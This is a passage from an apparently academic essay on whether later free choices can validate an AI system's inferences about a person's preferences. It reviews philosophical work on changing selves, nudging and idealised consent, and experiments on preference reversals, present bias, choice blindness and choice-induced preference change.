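Carter's restriction excludes consent that someone has manufactured. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, raises a problem that remains even when nobody has been manipulated and the later preference is entirely reasonable. In her first example, Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realises that if she works she will be glad of it tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to conceive a child could reason the same way, since she would love the child and be glad she had him, and yet she should wait.

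In Harman's most contested example, parents must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decline, deafness will help form their child's character. They will love the person he becomes and will not wish he had become someone else. Harman thinks this later preference is reasonable, but that the parents should still choose the implant.

All these inferences seem to rely on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in future, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or judge their value. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. Beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same, so a future self with better evidence is something like an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change without new evidence,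 because people form attachments. The young mother, for example, loves a particular child who did not exist when she made her decision.

The girl would be glad either way, since if she waited she would love a different child. Harman argues that this does not fully explain the trouble, because it would make both options look acceptable, when one of them is not. Measuring how glad she would be does not help either, because the worse choice can bring more gladness. For example, a mother of four who is barely coping knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly satisfied at having been prudent if she did not.

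The teenager's case is enough to refute the principle, so the argument does not depend on the disputed claim about deafness. Harman still thinks later gladness is usually a good sign that a choice was right. It stops being one when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone, or when the person can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. The last two conditions rarely apply to an evening's reading, but they are more likely to apply to a match made by a matchmaking service. If a woman would not undo her marriage ten years later, that does not show that the service correctly inferred what she wanted when she joined.

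### Adapting to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss what he called adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing the change. If someone later puts good grapes within the fox's reach, it may still freely leave them alone, because a choice based on an adaptive preference can meet every condition for freedom that concerns only the moment of choosing.

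Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose someone who grew up in the country moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If she prefers it because she now knows both, her preference should survive a move back, but if she has merely adapted, she will soon prefer the country again. A reading app could run a similar test by making essays scarce for a month and then restoring them. If a user went back to essays, that would suggest her taste for clips had been an adaptation. If she kept watching clips, the result would be harder to interpret, since a habit can also outlast the conditions that produced it.

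People sometimes prefer their own circumstances for reasons other than sour grapes. Harman cites a paper by Elizabeth Barnes criticising the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf have merely adapted to it. Harman agrees that nothing need be wrong with their preference, but denies that it shows that deafness is as good as hearing. A preference can be sound even if its object is not the better option, and a record of choices is mainly evidence about the preference.

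Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, considers people who choose under pressure and know it. In one example, Janet takes a miserable job because it is the only way to feed her children. Edelman thinks that if her choice shows any preference, it is for a better set of options, and suggests asking people in her position whether they wish they had faced a different choice. Janet would say yes, but someone whose wants had adapted to their circumstances might well say no, so the question would detect pressure more reliably than adaptation.

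### Experiences that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul went further in *Transformative Experience* (2014), arguing that for some decisions no judge can be both informed and unchanged. Paul's examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, all your friends have become vampires and tell you that they would never go back. You cannot know what it is like until you do it, and doing it will change what you care about. Your friends' reports are sincere and based on experience, but becoming vampires has also changed what your friends care about.

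The premise that experience improves judgement is harder to defend when the same experience both informs a person and changes the standard by which she uses that information. Paul suggests that a person deciding whether to have such an experience can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. That may help her decide, but an outsider cannot use it to score a prediction about what she wanted beforehand.

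Most choices that an app records change a person far less than becoming a parent does, although laboratory experiments suggest that even small choices can slightly alter later preferences. Years of daily use are closer to Paul's cases. Someone who has read nothing longer than a caption since she was twelve may sincerely find essays tedious, and she can't easily judge what she would have valued if she had grown up reading longer work.

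### Weighing selves across time

If neither the earlier nor the later self is always right, one might give each some weight. Derek Parfit supplied several of the cases in this debate, including one about two operations that Harman discusses. On Thursday, a patient would rather have a painful operation on Sunday than a more painful one on Saturday. She wakes on Sunday with no memory of Saturday and doesn't know whether she had the operation that day. She now hopes that she did, even though it involves more pain in total, because the pain would be over. She has learned nothing new about pain. Her preference has reversed only because her position in time has changed.

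Parfit's other well-known case favours the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she may reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, and that his older self cannot release her from it. The older man has more experience, but its main effect may have been to make him comfortable.

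In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer reports Parfit's objection to subjectivism, roughly the view that a person's reasons come from her desires. Parfit objects that subjectivism cannot explain why reasons she will have later should matter to her now. Shemmer thinks Parfit is partly right, since future reasons sometimes, but not always, have authority in the present.

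Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), asks what to do when your choice will determine what you prefer. Suppose that if you marry you will prefer being single, and if you stay single you will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that you should compare how much you would favour each life while leading it, and disregard how you would feel about a life you never led. For the reading-app user, this would mean comparing her attitude to clips after a month of clips with her attitude to essays after a month of essays. The app can observe only one of those months, so her actual later choices give it only half of the comparison.

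Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of their preferences. Suppose that at sign-up the user valued an essay at 10 and a clip at 4, and that she now values an essay at 5 and a clip at 7. If the earlier self has weight *w* and the later self has the rest, the essay has the higher average whenever

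$$10w+5(1-w)>4w+7(1-w),\quad\text{that is, whenever } w>\tfrac14$$

The earlier self's preference wins with only a little over a quarter of the weight, because she cared about the difference three times as much as the later self does. But the app could not calculate this from her choices alone. To infer how strongly she prefers one option, it would have to assume how reliably she chooses. To compare that strength between two dates, it would also have to assume that both sets of numbers are on the same scale.

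Giving past selves any weight is controversial. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. When the day comes and he no longer wants to, hardly anyone would tell him to go. Pettigrew argues that people still owe something to earlier selves whose sacrifices benefit them. That reply is more convincing for someone who spent ten years training as a surgeon than for the boy, who gave up nothing. It also implies that the user's answers at sign-up deserve little weight now, while the preferences behind a year spent learning to read difficult essays might deserve more. An AI system that acts for her must weight her past and present selves somehow, even if its designers never state the weights. Always following the latest choice gives every earlier self a weight of zero.

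### Content with either option

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Their test was whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden (2017) argued that the book switches between two readings of that phrase and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one. According to the summary in *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), he thinks one reading covers only self-control problems, which he considers relatively rare, and the other lets a nudger's wishes override the individual's preferences.

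Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, replied by separating three situations. Sometimes people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them find it, as a clear road sign does. Sometimes they want help with self-control, as Sunstein thinks many people do. But sometimes they would be content with the results of two or more nudges, so their own judgement doesn't determine which one to use.

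Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of this last situation. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her employer enrols her in the expensive Gold plan, and she prefers Gold. In both worlds, she is free to switch and has experience of her plan. An AI system that predicted "Bronze" in the first world and "Gold" in the second would be right each time, even if it had caused her preferences by choosing the default.

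Sunstein suggests that in such cases one might investigate people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. Sugden objects that preferences which depend on the context cannot be used to decide which context to create. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises his reply as the claim that the phrase "as judged by themselves" is useful only if it provides a way to decide between the judgements a person makes in different contexts. He also thinks that appealing to welfare apart from people's preferences gives nudgers room to pursue their own aims.

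Sugden is right that we cannot use Mary's satisfaction to decide between the plans, but his objection is weaker against Sunstein's suggestion about active choosers. Having to choose is also a context, but nobody has selected an answer for her, and that seems a good reason to give it more weight than a default. However, this reason comes from a view about fair conditions for choosing, not from Mary's judgements. If she has to choose and finds that she would be happy with either plan, there may be nothing more to discover about her preferences.

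### What a better-informed self would choose

Another response is to rely on what people would choose if they knew more and thought more carefully, rather than on what they actually choose. A system could then disregard choices people make while drunk, addicted or misinformed, without preferring the earlier or the later self. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a version of this idea for humanity as a whole. Roughly, an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agree.

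The philosophy of paternalism has its own version, hypothetical consent. Phipps-Morgan applies it to a Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion to survive and refuses it after reflecting on her faith and character. Phipps-Morgan concludes that doctors may give her the blood because she would consent if she were fully rational. The argument is that a fully rational person would choose what is best for her, and that nobody can have a good life without the chance to live a normal span. Since the actual patient refused, this consent comes entirely from a theory of what makes a life good.

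Dworkin, who also appealed to what fully rational people would accept, warned that a dispute about what is rational may be a disguised dispute about values. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, criticizes consent-based arguments for overriding people's choices more broadly. He finds most of them incoherent or lacking in moral force, and argues that the few that succeed ultimately depend on the idea of doing people good. He would prefer policymakers to say so openly and weigh the benefit against the loss of liberty.

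There may also be more than one idealised self. Someone who reads the best arguments for religious faith before the best arguments against it might end up with different convictions than if they had read them in the opposite order. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this by having the system act only where the extrapolated wishes converge. Defenders add that choosing any of the resulting outcomes could still be far better than ignoring people's wishes. How much would converge is unknown, and people may most need guidance on the questions where their reflections diverge.

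No actual choice can prove or disprove a claim about what an idealised self would choose. In *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Van De Veer (1979) says hypothetical consent would be better called "atemporal", because it concerns what a person would accept under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Suppose an app predicts that a fully informed user would choose essays over clips. It gives her reviews, samples and a free morning, and she picks a clip. The designers can always reply that she was still not informed enough.

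They could make the claim more testable by predicting that each addition of information or time will move her choices towards essays. But people's choices do not always move steadily towards their considered view. A patient who learns the risks of an operation may refuse it, then accept it once she also learns the risks of going without. Her refusal would be free and better informed than her original opinion, but contrary to her considered view.

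## Laboratory experiments in which people choose more than once

Laboratory experiments are well suited to testing an inference against a later choice, because researchers can decide what people choose between, give them the relevant facts and ask them again later. Ellis and Huang obtained a fairly good result in a lottery experiment with 267 subjects. The agent that had seen a subject's first 13 choices predicted 74% of the next 13, and the agent that had only the subject's written instructions predicted 71%. Both agents ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.5.

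An agent given no information about the subject scored 65%, presumably because people often agree about which lottery is better. Seeing 13 choices closed only about a quarter of the gap between 65% and a perfect score. Much of that gain came early, since an agent shown two choices on the less obvious questions did as well as one given the written instructions. A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so a better agent would probably not have learned much more from those choices.

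The instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters and seem to have left things out. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, working from each subject's 13 choices, they averaged 1,546 characters, and an agent that read them scored 73%. People whose choices departed most from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, were the hardest to predict. Each extra departure lowered the score of the agent with instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the agent with choices by 2.6.

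The two agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions. Each question had two possible answers, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed, and a lead of three points implies that the agent with choices was right in about 56% of the disagreements. This is weak evidence for trusting what people do over what they say. When the researchers gave a single agent both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67% of disagreements if it ran on Claude and in 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4, so the preference it inferred depended partly on which company's model was used.

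Subjects also had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, with money at stake. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. This supports using later choices as ground truth, because it suggests that people cannot reliably say which inference about them is accurate.

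Still, lotteries are an easy test. Subjects could see the odds on the screen, they answered both sets of questions in one short session, and neither lottery in a pair was more tempting at the moment of choice than it had been earlier. The agents could not influence anyone's taste for risk. Even so, both agents did much worse on the difficult questions than on the obvious ones, where the agent with choices scored 99%. It is unknown how close 70% is to the best possible score on the difficult questions, because no question came up twice in the same form and the researchers never measured how often subjects would repeat their own answers. Ellis and Huang warn that evaluation becomes harder where people are biased towards immediate rewards, since it may then be unclear what they truly prefer.

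### Picking one bet and pricing the other higher

A person's answers can conflict even when her situation has hardly changed. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94. Subjects chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

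Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. Yet 127 of the 173 students in the first experiment put a higher price on the long shot every time they had picked the safer bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, a change in which option a person favours when the method of asking changes but the options do not. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because subjects had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the choices they went on to reverse averaged about 3, as did those they did not.

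The students in that experiment were only imagining the bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another with 14 people who played for money on a roulette wheel. Each subject answered every question three times. Before the final answer, the experimenter reminded him of the first two and invited him to reconsider. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they had picked the safer bet, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including on bets that lose money on average.

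The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the effect had no bearing on economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and subjects' suspicion that the earlier experimenters, who were psychologists, were deceiving them. They then designed an experiment to rule out as many as they could. The reversals remained, and were more common among subjects who played for real money.

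| Experiment | Price subjects named | Real bets | Picked the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Picked the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, first | Selling | No | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, second | Buying | No | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, third | Selling | Yes | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott | Selling | No | 56% | 11% |
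| Grether and Plott | Selling | Yes | 70% | 13% |

In all three experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic formally tested and rejected the idea that people have one fixed preference and sometimes misreport it. If that were true, the two kinds of reversal would be about equally common. They think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. The $4 starting point for the safer bet is already nearly right, but the $16 starting point for the long shot is far too high. When people pick between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chances of winning and the possible losses count for more. One subject said he looked at the odds when choosing, but at the points he could win when naming a price.

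Other economists suspected the payment scheme. Grether and Plott, like the psychologists, had paid subjects by comparing their prices with a random counter-offer. In theory, this scheme might give someone who violates expected utility theory a reason to misstate her price. Under a different account, based on regret, people's choices really are circular: they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding a sum of cash between a subject's two prices and asking her to choose between the cash and each bet. Suppose she prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $3.50, but takes $4 in cash over the long shot. Judged by her own choices, her price for the long shot was too high. About two thirds of the reversals were of this kind, and only about a tenth involved circular choices. The effect also appeared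 under a payment scheme without the suspected flaw.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview with one student shows that repetition does not settle which answer is right. All three times he was asked to choose, he picked the safer bet, which offered 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points. He also priced that bet at 400 points three times, and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and prices were both stable, but they contradicted each other. An experimenter could in principle sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, buy the safer bet back for 400, and start again with a profit of 150 points.

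In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed 11 people to resolve contradictions like this one. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how they could lose points in a cycle. Two refused to change anything and insisted that all their answers were sincere.

In these experiments people gave the price after making the choice, but few people would conclude that the price corrected the choice, or that the choice would have corrected the price if the order had been reversed. The reading app would have the same problem if it asked its user to rate essays and clips out of ten at sign-up and then recorded what she opened. A mismatch might mean that her tastes had changed, or only that rating and choosing draw attention to different things. To tell which, the app would have to ask in the same way both times.

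### Choosing for next week and choosing for now

Timing affects people's choices even when they are asked in the same way both times. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. People could choose fruit or snacks like chocolate bars and crisps. They first said which snack they wanted for the following week. A week later, the experimenters returned, denied having any record of the earlier choices, and told people to take whatever they liked.

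About half of the participants had asked for fruit, and roughly seven in ten of those took an unhealthy snack when the day came. Of the 101 people who had first picked an unhealthy snack, only about five switched to fruit. If people had simply been unsure what they wanted, more would have switched from unhealthy snacks to fruit.

People might have switched because they had failed to foresee how hungry they would be. Read and van Leeuwen checked this by approaching some people just after lunch on both occasions and others late in the afternoon on both occasions. Among people who had picked fruit, 82% of those who were hungry both times gave it up, compared with 62% of those who had just eaten both times. Both groups were about as hungry when they planned as when they chose, so they could have used their present appetite to predict their future one. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers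 who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is, but they are more willing to demand self-control of their future selves than of their present ones.

Economists represent this with a general version of the earlier calculation about planning to read an essay:

$$U=u_0+\beta\left(\delta u_1+\delta^2u_2+\dots+\delta^Tu_T\right)$$

Here *u*₀ is the value a person gets now, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the values in later periods. The factor δ reduces value steadily with each period of waiting. The factor β, which was one half in the essay calculation, applies once to all future values, however distant. Economists call a β below 1 present bias.

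Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1, so that only the difference between now and later matters. A person can choose between a reward worth 8 on Friday and one worth 10 on Saturday. A week ahead, she values them at 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she plans to wait for Saturday. When Friday arrives, the smaller reward is immediate and counts for its full 8, while Saturday's still counts for 7, so she takes the smaller one. She switches even though she has learned nothing and neither reward has changed. Anyone with a β below 0.8 would do the same, while someone with a β of 0.9 would keep to the plan.

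Suppose someone asks her on Saturday about the following weekend. Both rewards are in the future again, so she says she would wait. Her choices in order are to wait, not to wait, and to wait. An engineer who uses a later free choice to judge her original plan will report that the plan was wrong about what she wants if the test ends on Friday, and right if it ends on Saturday.

The order of the choices therefore doesn't show which one is considered. Economists often treat β as a bias and judge people's welfare by their plans, but the formula fits the behaviour equally well if the plans are the error, perhaps because people find it easy to choose virtuously for their future selves. The snack experiment gives some reason to distrust plans too, because people's hunger when they planned changed what they asked for, although it was irrelevant to what they should eat a week later. Among people who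 were going to be hungry on the day, 44% of those who planned after lunch asked for fruit, against 22% of those who planned while hungry. Among people who would have just eaten on the day, the figures were 74% and 56%.

To identify a considered choice, an experimenter would need evidence about how people made it, such as whether they had time to think and whether they would stand by it in a different mood. Read and van Leeuwen recorded what people took but did not ask whether they were later glad they had taken it.

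### Choosing from memory

Someone who has recently tried two options, and is about to have one of them again, seems well placed to know which she prefers. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) set up almost exactly this situation in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them found less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. All of them expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

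Twenty-two of the 32 people chose the longer trial, which included all the pain of the short trial plus more. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

The students had used a dial throughout to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds, the average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, where it then fell by about 2.7 during the extra half-minute. Kahneman and colleagues had found in other studies that people judge a painful episode largely by the average of its worst moment and its last. If the rating at 60 seconds was the worst in each trial, the short trial scores about (8.4 + 8.4)/2 = 8.4 and the long trial about (8.3 + 5.7)/2 = 7.0. The long trial was therefore better on that measure, although its total discomfort was greater. Individual results fit this account. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen by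 the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost equally.

The study distinguishes experienced value, how good or bad something is while it is happening, from remembered value, how good or bad it seems in retrospect. The students chose by remembered value. They tended to say, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest. Seventeen of them correctly recalled that it had lasted longer, but this had little to do with which trial they chose. "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense," one student muttered after comparing the two durations.

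Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They argue that nobody would keep a hand in slowly warming water if an experimenter offered a dry towel after the first minute. Nothing the students said suggested that they were accepting a little pain in exchange for a better memory. One could defend such a trade, since people have to live with their memories, but a slightly less unpleasant memory of cold water is not worth much.

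The reply is stronger in medicine, where a less unpleasant memory might determine whether a patient comes back for the next examination. The students in the cold-water experiment had no such benefit. Patients having a colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel, also rated it by its worst and final moments, and its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect on their ratings. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a doctor should prolong such a procedure so that it ends more gently, given that the patient would suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad.

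The cold-water result is awkward for anyone who wants to use later choices as ground truth, because the experiment met most of the conditions. The students chose freely, they had recently experienced both options, and nobody was selling them anything. A system that predicted the long trial for every student would have been right 69% of the time, while a system that correctly worked out which trial hurt less, and assumed that students would choose it, would have been right 31% of the time. Later choices worked well as a benchmark for what the students would do, but they led to the wrong conclusion about which trial was less painful. One remedy would have been to show the students both dial readings before they chose, so they no longer had to rely on memory.

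### Putting both choices on one screen

Several experiments have let people reconsider their choices. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) studied six axioms, which are rules of consistency from decision theory. Under one rule, if you choose A when B and C are also available, you should still choose A when only B is. The researchers explained each rule to 110 people, mainly students, using coloured circles instead of mathematics. Participants then decided, with money at stake, whether the rule should make a relevant choice for them, and about 85% accepted each rule. Next, they made a series of lottery choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Anyone who broke a rule they had accepted was shown the rule and their choices side by side, and could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

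In 47% of the 468 conflicts, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. In 13%, they gave up the rule and kept their choices. In 37%, they left the conflict unresolved, and in the remaining few, they did something else.

Before that last stage, accepting a rule barely predicted behaviour. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who had turned it down broke it 24% of the time. When people saw the conflict between a rule and their choices and resolved it, they sided with the rule more than three times as often as with their choices, so in these cases the later choice was usually the mistake by their own account. Anyone who had only checked the first answers against the lottery choices would have wrongly concluded that people did not really care about the rules.

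People who learn that their choices break a rule they accepted may change those choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six absurd rules, each the opposite of a real one, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A." Only about 11% of people accepted them. When those people's lottery choices then broke an absurd rule, they changed the choices to fit it in 20% of cases and gave up the rule in 35%. The fairest comparison is among people who had accepted both a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 40% of conflicts and the absurd one in 19%. The 19% is a rough estimate of how often such people will change their choices to fit any rule an experimenter shows them. It is not small, but it probably overstates the problem for everyone else, because these people had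 already accepted a rule that makes no sense.

People can also see a conflict without understanding it. The most popular rule, which 90% accepted, was to take any lottery that gives a better chance of reaching every prize level. Yet people changed their choices to fit it in only 29% of conflicts and left 49% unresolved. They probably couldn't see how the rule applied to the lotteries in front of them, since a principled objection to better odds seems unlikely. Some were also tired. In one version of the experiment, where turning a rule down cost a dollar and people therefore faced more conflicts, the share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

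Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choice in several ways. One version might show a gamble in two stages, as successive chance events, and another might show the overall odds of each outcome. In one example, 25% of students picked the safer investment in the two-stage version and 43% picked it in the other. The researchers then showed students pairs of their own choices that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. About half of the screens were placebos, which showed pairs that already agreed.

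The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs towards agreement, but changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs. So being asked to reconsider rarely made students change their answers by itself. The placebos don't fully rule out that students were responding to a hint, because telling a student that she made opposite choices in two questions gives her a hint that a student with matching answers doesn't get. Students rarely said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, and they said so slightly more often when they had kept a conflict than when they had removed it.

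The median student began with 6 conflicts and finished the first session with 2. At the start of the second session the number had risen again but stayed below its starting level, even among students who saw new sums of money and so could not have been repeating remembered answers. By the end the median was 1. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the variance of what looked like random error in the students' behaviour had fallen by 70%. The average willingness to take risks did not change systematically. An engineer who needed only the group average could therefore have used the first answers, but one who wanted to act for a particular student would have done much better with the revised ones.

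Reconsidering did not reduce violations of one rule, which holds that when you reach a decision, it shouldn't matter what else you could have chosen on the way there. Students broke it in 13.9% of the possible cases at the beginning and 14.2% at the end, after several invitations to think again. If the screens had simply pushed people towards consistency, violations of this rule should have fallen as they did for the others, so the exception makes the rest of the results more believable. Some people probably do care about the options they could have chosen earlier.

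These two studies are the best evidence that some later choices deserve more trust than earlier ones. The revised choices deserve more trust because people could see both of their earlier answers when they made them and could move in either direction. The lottery choices in the first study did not deserve more trust just because they came later.

Several doubts remain. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that these experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching", since the researcher has to explain the rule before participants can decide whether they meant to break it. The result can depend on the explanation. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against one of the rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck later used, and most of those who had broken the rule kept breaking it. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*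 (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that it is always wrong to respond differently to two equivalent descriptions. The choice of description can itself convey information, as when someone calls a glass half empty because it used to be full.

When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students why they had revised a choice, 45.7% of the answers were that the first choice had been a mistake, and another 38.4% were that answering all the questions had changed what the student wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rules, because thinking had helped students to understand their own preferences. But the second answer can also be taken literally. If so, the experiment had helped to produce a new preference rather than uncover an existing one, and the student's first answer was true when she gave it.

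### Choices that create the preference

Two lines of research suggest that choosing something, or believing that one has chosen it, can make a person like it more. The first began in 2005, when Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, and a few praised features, such as earrings, that the woman they had chosen did not have. Johansson and Hall named this choice blindness.

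In 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether the trick had any lasting influence. They again swapped some of the faces, then had people choose a second time from the same pairs and rate every face. When people had not noticed a swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally turned down, and they rated it higher. A false belief about their first choice had altered a second choice that was free by any ordinary standard. Nobody pressed them, the options were in plain view, and they had seen both faces before.

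In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their views on political issues and secretly changed some of the recorded answers to the opposite side. People corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, their views had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people whom the experimenters had asked to give arguments for the altered answer. People seem to infer what they think partly from what they believe they said, and arguing for a position seems to help entrench it.

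The reading app could have the same effect without any trickery. If it wrongly infers that its user loves history and displays that inference at the top of the screen, she may choose more history than she otherwise would. Her later choices would then seem to confirm the inference. Hiding the inference until after the test would avoid this particular error.

The second line of research goes back to 1956, when the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each woman choose one of two products to take home, and then had her rate them all again. Ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one, especially when the two had similar ratings at the start. Psychologists have repeated this experiment, known as the free-choice paradigm, many times. The usual explanation is that people dislike the thought of having given something up, so they decide it wasn't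 so good.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives more information about what the person already liked. Suppose a woman really values a toaster at 7 and a radio at 5, but first rates both at 6. She will probably choose the toaster because she already prefers it. If her second ratings are closer to the truth, they will be about 7 and 5. The gap will have grown from 0 to 2, and a researcher who treats the first ratings as exact will report that choosing the toaster made her like it more.

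Chen and Risen showed that the problem was real by changing the order, so that some people evaluated the items twice before choosing. The evaluations still drifted apart in favor of the item that people later chose, although the choice could not have caused the drift because it had not happened yet. Decades of results had therefore mixed together choices that revealed a preference and choices that altered one.

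Researchers have since tried to isolate the effect of choosing on preferences. In the simplest design, some people rate the items, choose, and rate them again, while others rate the items twice before choosing. Researchers count only the extra change in the first group's ratings as an effect of choosing. Another design prevents the choice from reflecting existing preferences. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues had people "choose" between holiday destinations hidden behind meaningless symbols, telling them that the names would appear too briefly to notice. A computer had decided the outcome at random, so the choice could not reveal what people already liked. They still rated a destination higher after believing that they had picked it, but not when they knew that the computer had picked it for them.

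A 2021 review by Adi Enisman and colleagues combined 43 experiments whose designs avoided Chen and Risen's objection. The average effect was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is moderate for psychology. Sharot and colleagues still detected the change in preference two and a half to three years after people had chosen between holiday destinations. Chen and Risen were right that earlier researchers had misread their evidence, but later experiments still found the effect.

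The statistical point in this dispute means that a gap between the user's ratings when she signed up for the reading app and her later choices need not show that her tastes have changed. Two imprecise measurements will often disagree. The surviving effect means that agreement is not entirely independent evidence of her tastes either. When the app asked her to choose between an essay and a clip that she liked about equally, picking the essay may have made her slightly more inclined towards it from then on. The app could estimate this effect by skipping the questions for a random group of new users and comparing what they open with what other new users open. The effect would matter most when she likes two options about equally, which is also when the app has the least other evidence about what she wants.

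## Studies of people who label AI answers

Labelers usually judge a pair of AI answers only once. If developers showed a labeler the same pair a few days later, her second judgement would be a small-scale later free choice and could be used to check the first. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, criticize most surveys for teaching people's values to AI systems for leaving out this step. They repeated questions about moral choices rather than AI answers, but their participants compared options in pairs, as labelers do.

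Participants read about two fictional patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life the transplant would add and how many elderly people depended on them. In the larger of two studies, participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

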